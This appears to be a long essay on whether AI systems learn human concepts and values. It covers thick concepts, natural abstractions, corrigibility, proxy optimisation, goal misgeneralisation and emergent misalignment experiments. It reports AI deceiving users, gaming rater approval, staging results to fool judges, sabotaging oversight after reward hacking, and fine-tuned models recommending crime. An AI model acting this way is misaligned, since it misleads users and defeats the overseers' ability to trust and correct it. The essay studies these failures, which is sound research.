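Moral philosophers have debated a similar question since the early 1980s about what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* calls thick concepts. These concepts, such as "cruel", "tactful" and "courageous", give more information about an act than thin ones such as "good" and "right". On one view, "cruel" combines a neutral description of certain acts with a separable attitude of disapproval, so someone who didn't share the attitude could still learn the description and use it to pick out cruel acts.

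John McDowell challenged this view in 1981. According to Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context*, McDowell claimed that however many cruel acts we list, there may be no way to group exactly those acts together in neutral terms. Philosophers call this claim "shapelessness". Hiding a letter, pulling the legs off a fly and praising one child in front of another can all be cruel, and it is hard to see what else they share that kind acts lack. If McDowell is right, you may have to understand the point of calling things cruel before you can apply the word to new cases. Shapelessness is compatible with supervenience, the widely accepted principle that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some neutral way.

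Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue against shapelessness. They point out that our moral judgments closely follow neutral facts. When we hear that someone broke a promise, we think it was wrong. If we then learn that breaking it saved a life, we change our minds, and if we learn that many more people died as a result, we change them back. People learn moral words from a limited number of cases and then apply them to new ones, so Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that the neutral facts must contain some pattern that people have learned.

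Supervenience alone doesn't provide a pattern of that kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), it guarantees only generalisations that may be enormous lists of alternatives full of irrelevant detail. A list of every possible act, described atom by atom and marked "cruel" or "not cruel", would satisfy supervenience but give a learner nothing to generalise from. So the argument needs further premises about meaning or learning. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), finds the argument uncompelling and thinks there is some good reason to accept shapelessness. But Väyrynen notes that McDowell offered no direct argument for shapelessness and claimed only to remove a prejudice against it.

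The argument from learning does seem right that there must be a pattern in what people *call* cruel, because judging a new act cruel is a physical process in the brain, which someone could in principle describe in neutral terms. But that pattern may lie in people's reactions and not in the acts, and people can be wrong about what *is* cruel. Crowds once watched dogs attack a chained bear for fun, and a learner that had perfectly captured their use of "cruel" would have learned their mistake as well.

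The two positions differ on what an AI could learn from labelled examples. If McDowell is right, a system that describes acts only in neutral terms has no general rule to find, and it would have to learn to see acts roughly as people do. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, there is a rule, but it may be long and complicated, and a learner whose inductive bias favours other rules might need a huge number of examples to find it. On either view, the most promising thing for the AI to study is people. Language models can already apply "cruel" sensibly to new stories, but this doesn't decide between the positions, because their training text includes many cases of people using the word and giving reasons.

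Väyrynen also doubts that this is special to values. "Pain" may apply to creatures with no relevant physical feature in common, and philosophers of mind don't draw dramatic conclusions from that. This suggests that having no neutral pattern doesn't by itself make a category unusually hard to learn, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's worry about what determines the boundary in new cases.

### Human values as facts about humans

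Even if the boundary of "person" depends on what people care about, what people care about is a fact about the world. An AI that has to predict how people will vote, what they will buy or whom they will forgive has good reason to represent it. One commenter on Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) also expects such an AI to represent what people would come to value if they thought harder. The commenter argues that knowing what people are struggling to express makes it easier to predict how they will talk about their ideals, just as knowing the correct answer to a maths problem makes it easier to predict students' mistakes.

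This is a strong reason to expect advanced AI to learn a lot about human values, but it doesn't show that the AI will contain a single representation of them for engineers to find. Another commenter points out that what people pursue often differs from what they say they value. A good predictor would represent both, and wouldn't need to single out either as "human values".

A third commenter on the same essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, compares people to thermostats. You can say that a thermostat wants its sensor, the whole room or the whole world to be at 20 degrees, and its behaviour is too simple to show which description is correct. A superintelligent observer might have the same trouble working out what we want. People provide far more evidence than thermostats, since they argue about what they want and correct those who misunderstand them. But they provide the least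 evidence about situations nobody has thought about, which is where value-laden boundaries cause trouble.

Wentworth distinguishes people's values from the things they care about. He has given at least an 85% chance that the things people care about are natural abstractions. An earlier estimate of about 70% covered both this claim and the natural abstraction hypothesis. He is less certain that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because values differ so much between cultures.

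People in two countries can share a concept of liberty and disagree about how much of it to give up for safety. Similarly, an AI could share every concept that people use in a debate about euthanasia and still not know how they would want it to weigh a patient's wishes against the length of a life. Yudkowsky's examples blur this distinction between having concepts and knowing how to weigh them, because how people rank the things they value can help determine what a concept covers. People care about persons and happiness, but what counts as either depends partly on what they value. The 85% figure seems most plausible for "tree" and least plausible for "person" and "happiness".

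### The exchange between Wentworth and Yudkowsky

Wentworth wrote the essay to find a small difference in belief that would explain why he is so much more hopeful about AI than Yudkowsky. His best guess was that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth quotes Yudkowsky's earlier statement that AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and has no thoughts built from our concepts.

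If that were true, Wentworth argues, engineers could not give an AI human values or get it to follow instructions reliably, because it would have no faithful version of the concepts involved. An AI with the goal of keeping humans around would keep whatever fitted its own concept of a human, and might replace us with something easier to maintain. Attempts to read its thoughts would produce only rough correlations that failed in new situations. Wentworth says that in such a world he would find a 99% chance of doom reasonable. He admits that this picture is oversimplified. More realistically, human concepts could be translated into the AI's terms, but the translations would be so long that engineers would need extraordinary precision to instil them. If natural abstraction basically works, the translations are short and most of the technical approaches become possible again. He gives Yudkowsky's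 side a 10–20% chance of being basically correct.

A reader asked how an AI could deal with people without understanding their concepts. In reply, Wentworth imagined an AI that simulates the whole world as quantum fields. The simulation contains people, so the AI can predict them, but it never reasons in terms of "company" or "agreement". To pass an exam, it would work out which answers would lead the grader to award marks. The reader objected that the AI could also predict what people would accept as "the company", so it could follow our category if that were its goal.

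Wentworth offered the example while playing devil's advocate and doesn't expect real AI to work this way. But it shows that predicting how people use a concept is different from reasoning with it.

Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than the view Wentworth had attributed to him. He wouldn't be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects an AI's concepts to match ours less well when they are about actions and what one can do with things. He thinks the largest differences will be in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on facts about the mind that uses them.

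Yudkowsky's example is "easy to understand". Nothing in the outside world is easy in itself, and an AI might have nothing like the human feeling of effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven groups of methods would solve them, and have no general concept of easiness. Yudkowsky adds that the concept may be general enough for an AI to have some counterpart to it. He regards human values as heavily reflective, and says that most people don't notice when a boundary depends on their own minds because they project it onto the world.

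| Category | What settles a new case |
|---|---|
| Oak | Facts about the tree |
| Oak or Danish teaspoon | The definition |
| Poison | An experiment, once we have decided what counts as dead |
| Person | Facts about the individual, and which of them we care about |
| Easy to understand | Facts about whoever is trying to understand |

It isn't always clear which concepts are reflective. One reply in the discussion listed "appealing" as reflective and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not. Another participant disputed "marriage". After a divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest may say that a couple were never married, while a neighbour says that they were, because the two give different weight to religion and law. Others objected that any reflective concept becomes an ordinary one if we name the person it depends on. For example, whether a book is easy depends on who is reading it, but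 whether it is easy *for Alice* is a fact about Alice and the book.

Wentworth made much the same point about a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" in its own thinking as we do. But "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural category for anything that predicts humans, though he wasn't confident of this. Similarly, an architect who walks can learn which doors a wheelchair user will find hard to open without using that category to plan her own day. If AI systems have human concepts in this way, our intuitions about how the concepts will affect their behaviour are unreliable, because those intuitions come from people who apply the concepts to themselves. Engineers could still use the concepts, provided they didn't expect the AI to care about them automatically. Wentworth added that the first jobs he would want a powerful AI to do are closer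 to science and engineering, and shouldn't need many reflective concepts.

I think this is a good answer to the claim that an AI would lack our reflective concepts, but it doesn't solve the problem of boundaries. An AI can learn what Alice finds easy by watching her, but it can't observe her deciding a question she has never faced.

Yudkowsky had also doubted that current training methods could reliably aim an AI at the intended concept, even if the AI had a good counterpart of it. He guessed that more of the disagreement was about this. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to aim an AI reliably either. In his 2025 update, he says he hopes to look through an AI's concepts for a good target and then direct the AI's search for plans towards it.

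### Corrigibility and the restaurant

The two also disagree about corrigibility, the property of accepting correction. In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, proposed it as a goal for researchers. The institute's *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes a corrigible AI as one that reliably wants to help and not hinder its programmers, even as it becomes smarter and before its values are quite right. If corrigibility were a natural category, engineers might be able to aim for it without first specifying human values.

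Yudkowsky had hoped that corrigibility might have a simple core, which aliens building their own AI would also discover. He suggested that an AI could find this core by imagining that it was building another AI, while knowing that it was itself prone to mistakes, and asking how it would want the new one to behave. This procedure is highly reflective, but Wentworth points out that the resulting behaviour need not be, and that there may be another way to describe that behaviour.

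Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025) that a goal you pursue only as a step towards something else comes with limits on the damage you can do along the way. Suppose you care only about baking one cake. You don't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if you go out to buy cocoa for the cake, you do mind if the oven melts while you are away, because you still need the oven.

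Suppose a restaurant has several chefs, and none of them knows what customers will order tomorrow. A chef who wants the restaurant to succeed will avoid wasting ingredients, put the eggs where the others can find them, and behave predictably. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an AI with only this kind of goal and no final goal. It would try not to interfere with the steps that most agents need to take, whatever they ultimately want.

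One commenter objected that the chefs cooperate because they share an aim, and that an AI that shared no such aim with us might turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. Wentworth replied that it would do so only if this didn't interfere with other agents' plans, and that it would leave the batteries available for others to use. He described the idea as a rough mental picture without a formal definition.

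A rule that protects only what most possible agents need may not protect what humans in particular need. Energy and raw materials are useful for nearly any goal, but breathable air is useful mainly to things that breathe, so the rule could leave it out. To include air, someone would have to say whose plans count, and the AI would then need a category that depends on values.

### Extending a concept to a new case

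Carlsmith asks what an AI should do when it has to apply one of our concepts to a case we haven't considered. People with different values will disagree about, for example, whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments. But even people who start from the same values could refine their concepts differently and end up disagreeing, and there may be no fact about which refinement is correct. We could still care which one an AI uses, because one of them is ours. We may also be unable to describe how we refine our concepts. Teaching an AI to do it our way might then be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching mathematics, where any intelligent species might reach the same results.

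Some researchers think ethics is more like mathematics. In *Dialogue*, a 2026 exchange about whether good is a natural abstraction, the AI safety researcher known as davidad argues that recent language models have begun to grasp what good is, beyond copying human opinions. He compares this to calculating integrals, where aliens would have discovered mostly the same tricks. His opponent replies that if morality were like that, whole classes of moral problems would have accepted solutions by now. The opponent would want to see answers to lasting disputes, such as those over abortion and euthanasia, become common knowledge as evidence of progress.

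Davidad's case is based largely on long conversations with the models. That is weak evidence, because a model trained on human writing would sound morally sensible whether it had discovered something universal or learned our habits. He also accepts that the models still often try to deceive their users.

If Carlsmith is right, the correct boundary depends on facts about people. His standard is what people would endorse on reflection, after adjusting their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. Following how people use the word now would preserve their mistakes and leave new cases undecided. Different people might endorse different things on reflection, so somebody still has to choose whose reflection counts. Progress would also be hard to measure because, unlike with a forecast, no later event will show that an AI was wrong about the pigs.

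An AI may not need to meet this standard exactly. Carlsmith imagines an AI with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty". It could still behave honestly in every case that comes up, as people with slightly different ideas of honesty usually do. Many boundary cases also matter less because they are on the boundary. If you value life, a self-replicating pattern in a computer program may be neither clearly alive nor clearly not, but it probably lacks most of what you valued in living things. It also doesn't take subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. Carlsmith therefore suggests first building AI systems that avoid obviously dangerous behaviour, then using them to help with the harder questions.

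Carlsmith thinks we can't wait for that in the case of manipulation, since people would be relying on those same systems for advice. We have only a rough idea of what separates manipulation from fair persuasion. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but emotional rhetoric is hard to classify. Our idea comes from dealings between people, such as parents and children or advertisers and customers, and an AI might be able to predict and control our reactions far better than any parent or advertiser can. A superintelligent AI would probably know how we would extend the concept, so Carlsmith's main concern is whether it would be disposed to extend it that way. It couldn't always settle a doubtful case by asking us, because it might know that our answer would depend on how it worded the question, and it would first have to decide which wording was fair.

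## Having a concept and acting on it

An AI could know how people would classify every case and still pursue something else. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this possibility for years before any AI could hold a sensible conversation. Disagreements about what language models show often depend on the same distinction between understanding a concept and pursuing it.

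### Hibbard and the tiny smiling faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed making machines value human happiness rather than obey rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He argued that all laws are ambiguous and that a superintelligent machine might search them for loopholes, as a lawyer would. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this learned recognition permanently into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour had led to it. Hibbard recognised that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he took as his model a mother who values each of her children and attends to whichever one needs her.

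Yudkowsky objected that things other than happy people might satisfy the recogniser. In a 2003 message that Hibbard (2003) quotes in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, he imagined quintillions of microscopic mannequins. By 2006 his example was tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces covering the galaxy. In both versions the machine seems to work while it is weak, because it can then get smiles only by pleasing people, but it goes wrong once it can manufacture them.

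Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called it contradictory to assume that a machine could be intelligent enough to control a galaxy yet unable to tell a tiny drawing from a human face. He added in an email to a public mailing list, *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006), that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which would "certainly not be fooled".

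Yudkowsky replied in "Magical Categories" that Hibbard had confused discriminating with classifying. Discriminating between two pictures means noticing that they differ, which any computer can do by comparing pixels. Classifying them also requires deciding which differences matter. A molecular smiley face, the *Mona Lisa*, and a smiling person with a badly burned face all differ from the smiling people in the training photographs. Someone sorting paintings would probably count the *Mona Lisa* as smiling, but Hibbard would want his machine to ignore it and count the burned person. A superintelligence could see that all three cases are unusual and still put the boundary in the wrong place.

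It also wouldn't help if the machine worked out what Hibbard had meant. In his first emailed reply (2006), Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI is its code, including any faulty part, and isn't given that code to check and hand back.

In 2004, Hibbard had already replaced the fixed recogniser with one that would go on learning, with people's agreement as its reward. In his last reply in the thread (2006), he argued that people agree about most classifications, which is how they understand one another. A sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with them would therefore learn the consensus, which is clear that a molecular smiley face isn't a human. Hibbard said he would intervene if anyone tried to build the 2001 version. Yudkowsky, in his second reply (2006), treated the new design as the old one with an extra layer. He suggested that instead of the tiny faces the old design might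 produce, the new one might fill the galaxy with tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

Hibbard was right that a capable learner can pick up the human consensus. But his new design still needs a physical signal of agreement, such as a voice saying yes. A machine could know that a loudspeaker isn't a person and still build loudspeakers, if the sound alone triggered the reward.

### What language models have shown

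Language models classify cases like these much as people do. When one of Yudkowsky's critics asked a model about the molecular smiley faces, its answer was that making them would not be good. These models also learned from far more than labelled pictures. Yudkowsky had pointed out that photographs of living and dead people in ancient Greece could never teach an AI whether to switch off Terri Schiavo's life support, because nobody there was on life support. But a language model's training text includes years of argument about life support and about Schiavo.

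In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that this should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more optimistic. Barnett accepted that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values. He was addressing the problem of obtaining an explicit function that measures how good any outcome is, which requires more than an AI that understands values but less than one that acts on them. An AI that merely understands values might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4, then the leading model, answered moral questions openly and about as sensibly as an ordinary person, so Barnett thought its successors could serve as the function. He agreed that having such a function wouldn't make an AI care about the answers.

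Barnett had evidence that MIRI once considered this intermediate problem hard. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instruction left out other things he cared about. Today's models rarely make that kind of mistake with ordinary requests.

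In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had not believed since 1996 that a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He wrote that the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Barnett responded that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was attacking.

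One reader suggested that the two might disagree about whether engineers have to specify human values from scratch. If they do, the specification is enormous and almost any error could be fatal, but if a language model already contains a good approximation of those values, the specification could be as short as "ask the model what is good". A critic objected that "ring a random number and ask whoever answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes it. This answers the comparison with the telephone, but it leaves open whether the rest of the system would act on the model's advice, and whether that advice would remain good if the system searched for plans that the model would approve.

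Supporters of MIRI's position also have a reason to expect an AI to acquire understanding more easily than good aims. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will make bad predictions, and training will correct those beliefs. An AI with bad aims can predict chemistry perfectly, so training it to predict chemistry doesn't push it towards better aims. Critics answer that trainers can correct any behaviour they choose, including cruelty, as well as they can correct beliefs. This is right for behaviour that trainers see and judge correctly. But an AI that values honesty for its own sake would receive the same corrections as one that is honest because it expects to benefit.

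A year later, Barnett restated his point more strongly, saying that language models usually do what users mean as well as interpret it correctly. This is evidence about conduct, so "it understands but doesn't care" is not an adequate answer. It is strong evidence against the old picture of a machine that follows instructions so literally that the results are disastrous. It is weaker evidence about systems that search much harder for ways to reach a goal, or that can stop people from correcting them.

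The argument about who believed what has been bitter, partly because "Magical Categories" supports both sides. It contains these claims, among others:

| Claim from 2008 | How it looks now |
|---|---|
| Training a network on won and lost chess games is a naive way to get winning play | Mostly wrong: AlphaZero learned from the results of its own games, though it also searches ahead |
| The real problem is communicating boundaries such as that of "good", which training data can't fully convey | Too pessimistic about familiar cases; still open for cases nobody has discussed |
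| Labels alone don't determine how a learner will classify a new kind of case | Correct |
| Good behaviour from a weak AI doesn't show how a powerful one will behave | Unaffected by what language models have shown so far |
| An AI with a perfect concept of a smile would still be dangerous if smiles were its goal | Unaffected |

The second claim is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's later statement that he was always talking about preferences, since he wrote in the essay that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". But the essay's last claim is plainly about what an AI pursues. Yudkowsky's clearest mistake was about timing. In 2010 he praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny would be only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. If that had been true, an AI able to explain human values would have arrived too late for engineers to use. Rob Bensinger,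 also of MIRI, has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect models to handle language this well so early.

### Pointing at a concept the AI already has

Alignment researchers use "pointing" to mean making an AI's goals or behaviour depend on one particular concept among those it has. Pointing is much easier if the AI shares the concept we mean, but it still has to be done.

Textual inversion illustrates this in image generators, which turn a written description into a picture and represent each word as a list of several hundred numbers. Suppose you want pictures of your own clay teapot, for which no word exists. You supply three to five photographs of it. The procedure adjusts a single new list of numbers, leaving the generator unchanged, until using that list in place of a word produces pictures like the photographs. You can then use the list as a word, and ask for the teapot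 on a beach or in the style of a woodcut. The technique can also capture a painter's style.

A few photographs are enough because the generator already represents clay, handles, spouts and how light falls on a glaze. The photographs only have to specify one of the things it can already depict. If it had trained only on chest X-rays, five photographs of a teapot would not be enough.

Suppose an AI has a million concepts, including the one we mean. If a teacher can choose examples that each rule out half of the remaining candidates, 20 are enough, because 2^20 is just over a million. If the examples are drawn at random, Valiant's formula gives about 170 for 90% accuracy with 95% confidence, compared with trillions for the learner open to every category. If natural categories are the ones that minds tend to have already, they are useful in practice for alignment because the intended category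 is on a fairly short list.

Rival concepts are available to the model too. If every photograph shows the teapot on the same blue tablecloth, the new "word" may come to include the tablecloth. More capable models don't automatically fix this, because a richer model of the world makes every concept easier to point at, including the wrong ones. The intended concept has to be easier to point at than its rivals.

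Rivals are the main reason Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, gave only about a 10% chance that AI development would produce an aligned system without special effort. He thought a system was about 70% likely to have a simple representation of human values, but that even if it did, further training on human feedback had only a 10–20% chance of making it act on that representation.

Any record of what people want is only an imperfect proxy. Suppose people rate an AI's answers, and one time in a hundred they approve a bad answer because it looks good. After 20 ratings, there is an 82% chance that no such mistake has occurred, in which case the concepts "good" and "what the raters will approve" fit the data equally well. Collecting more data increasingly favors the wrong concept. After 10,000 ratings there will be about a hundred mistakes, and a learner that models the raters' weaknesses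 will score better than one that models goodness.

Wentworth's hopeful scenario therefore needs data good enough to rule out unrelated concepts, but too scarce or noisy to reveal the raters' habits. The AI would then use its concept of human values as a convenient approximation to the ratings. Wentworth says there may be no data that meets both conditions. If engineers try many training methods and keep the systems that seem to behave well, they repeat the problem, because they are selecting for the appearance of good behavior. One commenter added that a system good at predicting people would have separate concepts for what various groups *say* about values, and that these would match most feedback better than the values themselves. Wentworth agreed, and said his 10–20% had basically come from this.

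These figures are one researcher's judgment from 2020, and later language models have behaved well, which is some reason to raise them. But that behavior can't show which concept the models acquired, because a model acting on "good" and a model acting on "what raters approve" would do the same thing in nearly every ordinary conversation.

### Typical faces and highest-scoring faces

Even if engineers give an AI roughly the right concept, a boundary that sorts cases well may fail when the AI searches for the case with the highest score.

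Image generators can produce typical faces that most people would take for photographs. Some optimists argue from this that AI can learn complicated human concepts without leaving out anything important, and so might learn human values equally well. But the results are different when you search for an image that a face detector, which scores how face-like an image is, will rate as highly as possible. You can do this by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the score. Without an extra constraint to keep the image realistic, the result usually looks like no face at all, or like a nightmarish pattern of eyes and noses, although the detector scores it above any photograph of a person. The detector works on ordinary pictures because it learned from them, but nothing in its training made it accurate on images that no camera would take. Adversarial examples exploit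 the same weakness.

The same thing happens in a milder form whenever people choose the best of many options by an imperfect score. Suppose that

score = true value + error

where the true value and the error are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. You pick the option with the highest score. The true value and the error have the same distribution and contribute to the total in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of any score above the mean. If the winner scores 4, you should expect its true value to be about 2. More generally, the error's share of the excess is

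(variance of error) / (variance of true value + variance of error)

so a score with a third of the standard deviation in its errors would lose only a tenth.

This is disappointing rather than dangerous, because a wider search still finds better options, even though their true value is lower than their score. The highest-scoring of 1,000 options, for example, has an average score of about 4.6 and an average true value of about 2.3.

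Now suppose the error has a heavy tail, which means that very large errors are rare but far more common than a bell curve allows. For example, let the error always be at least 1, with a probability of 1/x³ that it exceeds any larger number x. The errors then vary slightly less overall than they did before, with a standard deviation of 0.87. But the results of a wide search are completely different:

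| Options searched | True value of the winner, bell-curve error | True value of the winner, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | just over 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | about 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | about 0.04 |

Among a million options, the largest error is usually around 100, while the best true value is only about 5. The option with the highest score is almost always the one with the largest error, and its true value is close to that of an option picked at random. A modest search helps, but a thorough one loses that benefit. Someone who tested the score on ten options at a time would find that it works well.

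A real search could do better than this example if its errors have an upper limit, since that also limits the damage. It could also do worse, because the example draws options at random, while an intelligent system can look for errors deliberately. When people supply the score, the errors include anything that could make a bad outcome look good to them. If they judge a plan by watching a video of its results, staging the video may be easier than achieving the results, particularly if the task is hard. More careful judges reduce the error in ordinary cases, but a wide enough search may still find the cases that fool them.

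### Do real systems maximise anything?

One reply is that the face detector is the wrong comparison, because nobody makes portraits by maximising a detector's score. The usual method combines a model of what realistic images look like with a push towards images that match the request. The model keeps the result within the range where the push is reliable. An AI could plan in the same way, by generating plans like those sensible people make and favouring the better ones. Developers already do something similar when they train language models on human ratings and penalise them for drifting too far from the text they originally learned to produce.

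This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an imperfect concept must lead to disaster. The table supports it, since choosing the best of ten plans does nearly as much good with heavy-tailed errors as with light-tailed ones. It also fits Carlsmith's point about how much pressure a concept has to withstand.

But staying close to what is typical makes it harder to produce anything new. If an image generator were trained on everything except faces, a detector could push it towards faces, but the generator's model of realistic images would not help, and the results would probably be bad. The same is true of plans. An AI that books flights can stick to things people have done many times, but one asked to cure a disease or design a new kind of reactor has to propose something nobody has tried, where neither its model of sensible plans nor its concept of a good outcome has been tested much. Its developers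 would also be under pressure to loosen the restriction, because a competitor's AI that searched more widely would often find higher-scoring plans.

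## Which category a network takes from its training

In the toy factory, every red toy is a ball, so no test on the factory's own output can reveal whether a learner has picked up "red" or "round". The test needs a toy the factory doesn't make, such as a red cube. Researchers have tested real networks this way, by training them on data that fit several categories and then giving them cases that fit one category but not another.

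### Coins, gems and crosses

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for its results instead of giving it correct answers to copy. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the network usually ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

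Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, because going right then sometimes failed to reach the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the network to find coins anywhere.

Small details can affect which of two categories a network uses. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a network learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalised by colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 networks to find coloured shapes in mazes, and these generalised more by shape.

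Brown and Young tested their networks on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that had never appeared in training. Each network behaved as if it had a ranking of the objects, rather than wandering at random, though nobody had trained it to have one. The researchers gave every object a score based on some of a network's choices, and the scores correctly predicted which object it would prefer in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

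The order of training also mattered. Many of the networks learned to pursue one object and then a second, and afterwards they still favoured features of the first. If both objects were red, the network came to favour red more strongly and learned less about the second object's shape than it otherwise would have. Two networks with the same final training can therefore generalise differently if their earlier training differed.

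### From insecure code to robbing banks

Language models learn many categories from text before anyone trains them for a particular job. Developers then often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. In what researchers call emergent misalignment, the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

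The training data fit at least two categories. One is "code with security holes", and another is something like "what an assistant would write if it didn't mind harming people". A model that had learned only the first would have answered the question about ruling the world as it did before this training.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that the effect isn't specific to code. The OpenAI team generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with both correct and incorrect answers. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The team counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

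| Training | Effect on answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Bad advice in one area | Broad misalignment |
| Good advice in the same area | None |
| Bad advice, given to a model that had no safety training | Broad misalignment |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards bad advice | Broad misalignment in many areas |
| Reinforcement learning in which the model cheats on real coding tasks | No broad misalignment, but more deception and more sabotage of oversight |
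| Insecure code, followed by 200 harmless examples | Misalignment disappears |

The result for reinforcement learning is especially informative because a reward is only a single number for each answer. In the fine-tuning experiments, by contrast, the bad answers came from a model instructed to give them, and 6,000 such answers could carry a lot of information about that model's general attitude. Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model being trained already represents it.

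### Why the broad category wins

These models changed in a recognisable direction outside programming. A learner that chose at random among all the rules that fit its training data, as in the counting argument, would have behaved erratically there. So something in the models favours the broad category.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared models that behaved badly only in the trained area with models that behaved badly in general, and found the general solution much easier to reach. It was more efficient, meaning that a smaller change to the network fit the data, and more stable, meaning that the fit survived disturbance better. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Soligo and colleagues avoided general bad behavior by adding a KL-divergence loss, which penalizes changes to the probabilities of the model's answers.

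Adjusting the training procedure might still lead a network to the narrow solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by fine-tuning one model on risky financial advice under several learning schedules, which vary the size of the training steps. Some schedules repeatedly raised the step size again, which can move a network from one solution to another. The researchers wanted a run that fitted the bad advice at least as well as another run but behaved better elsewhere. The few differences they found shrank as they collected more answers, which suggests that they were mostly noise. They searched with only one model and one dataset, so their result doesn't rule out a narrow solution that a different method could find.

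Another clue is how small a change is enough. A rank-1 adapter leaves a network's original numbers alone and adds a very simple correction to one of its tables of weights, W:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

Here *v* is a pattern to look for in the input and *u* is a direction to add to the output. All the adapter can do is add more of *u* when there is more of *v* in the input. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites earlier work in which a single adapter of this kind produced emergent misalignment. The adapter probably amplifies something the network already contains, because such a small correction seems too small to hold a new set of opinions about crime, medicine and world domination.

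Wang and colleagues looked for that something with a sparse autoencoder that had 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on bad advice. They then artificially raised or lowered these features, a technique called steering, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Several seemed to represent kinds of character, or personas. The feature with the strongest effect was a "toxic persona" feature, which was active in every misaligned model they examined. Raising it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it made the misaligned models behave better. Some models that reasoned in writing before answering mentioned a "bad boy persona".

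Paulo and Belrose showed that sparse autoencoders don't find the same features every time, so these ten aren't a definitive list. The steering results still show that a few directions inside the network affect its behavior across many subjects, and that finding doesn't depend on the list being unique.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with publicly available weights. Steering a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents, of the kind that models learn from, for the text most closely connected with these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

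Stories help explain why the broad category is easier to learn. A character who sabotages a colleague's work will often lie and make threats too, because writers keep villains in character. For a network that has learned from such text, "villain" is a natural category. You can recognise a villain from sabotaged code or from dangerous medical advice. Few texts describe someone who sabotages Python programs but is otherwise honest and kind. To learn the narrow category, the network would have to learn the sabotage and also that it implies nothing about the rest of someone's behaviour.

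But a category can be more natural in text than in the world. Real people who give bad advice about cars don't usually recommend bank robbery. The network has learned how vices go together in writing, including fiction, where they are probably more strongly correlated than in life.

### Other explanations and exceptions

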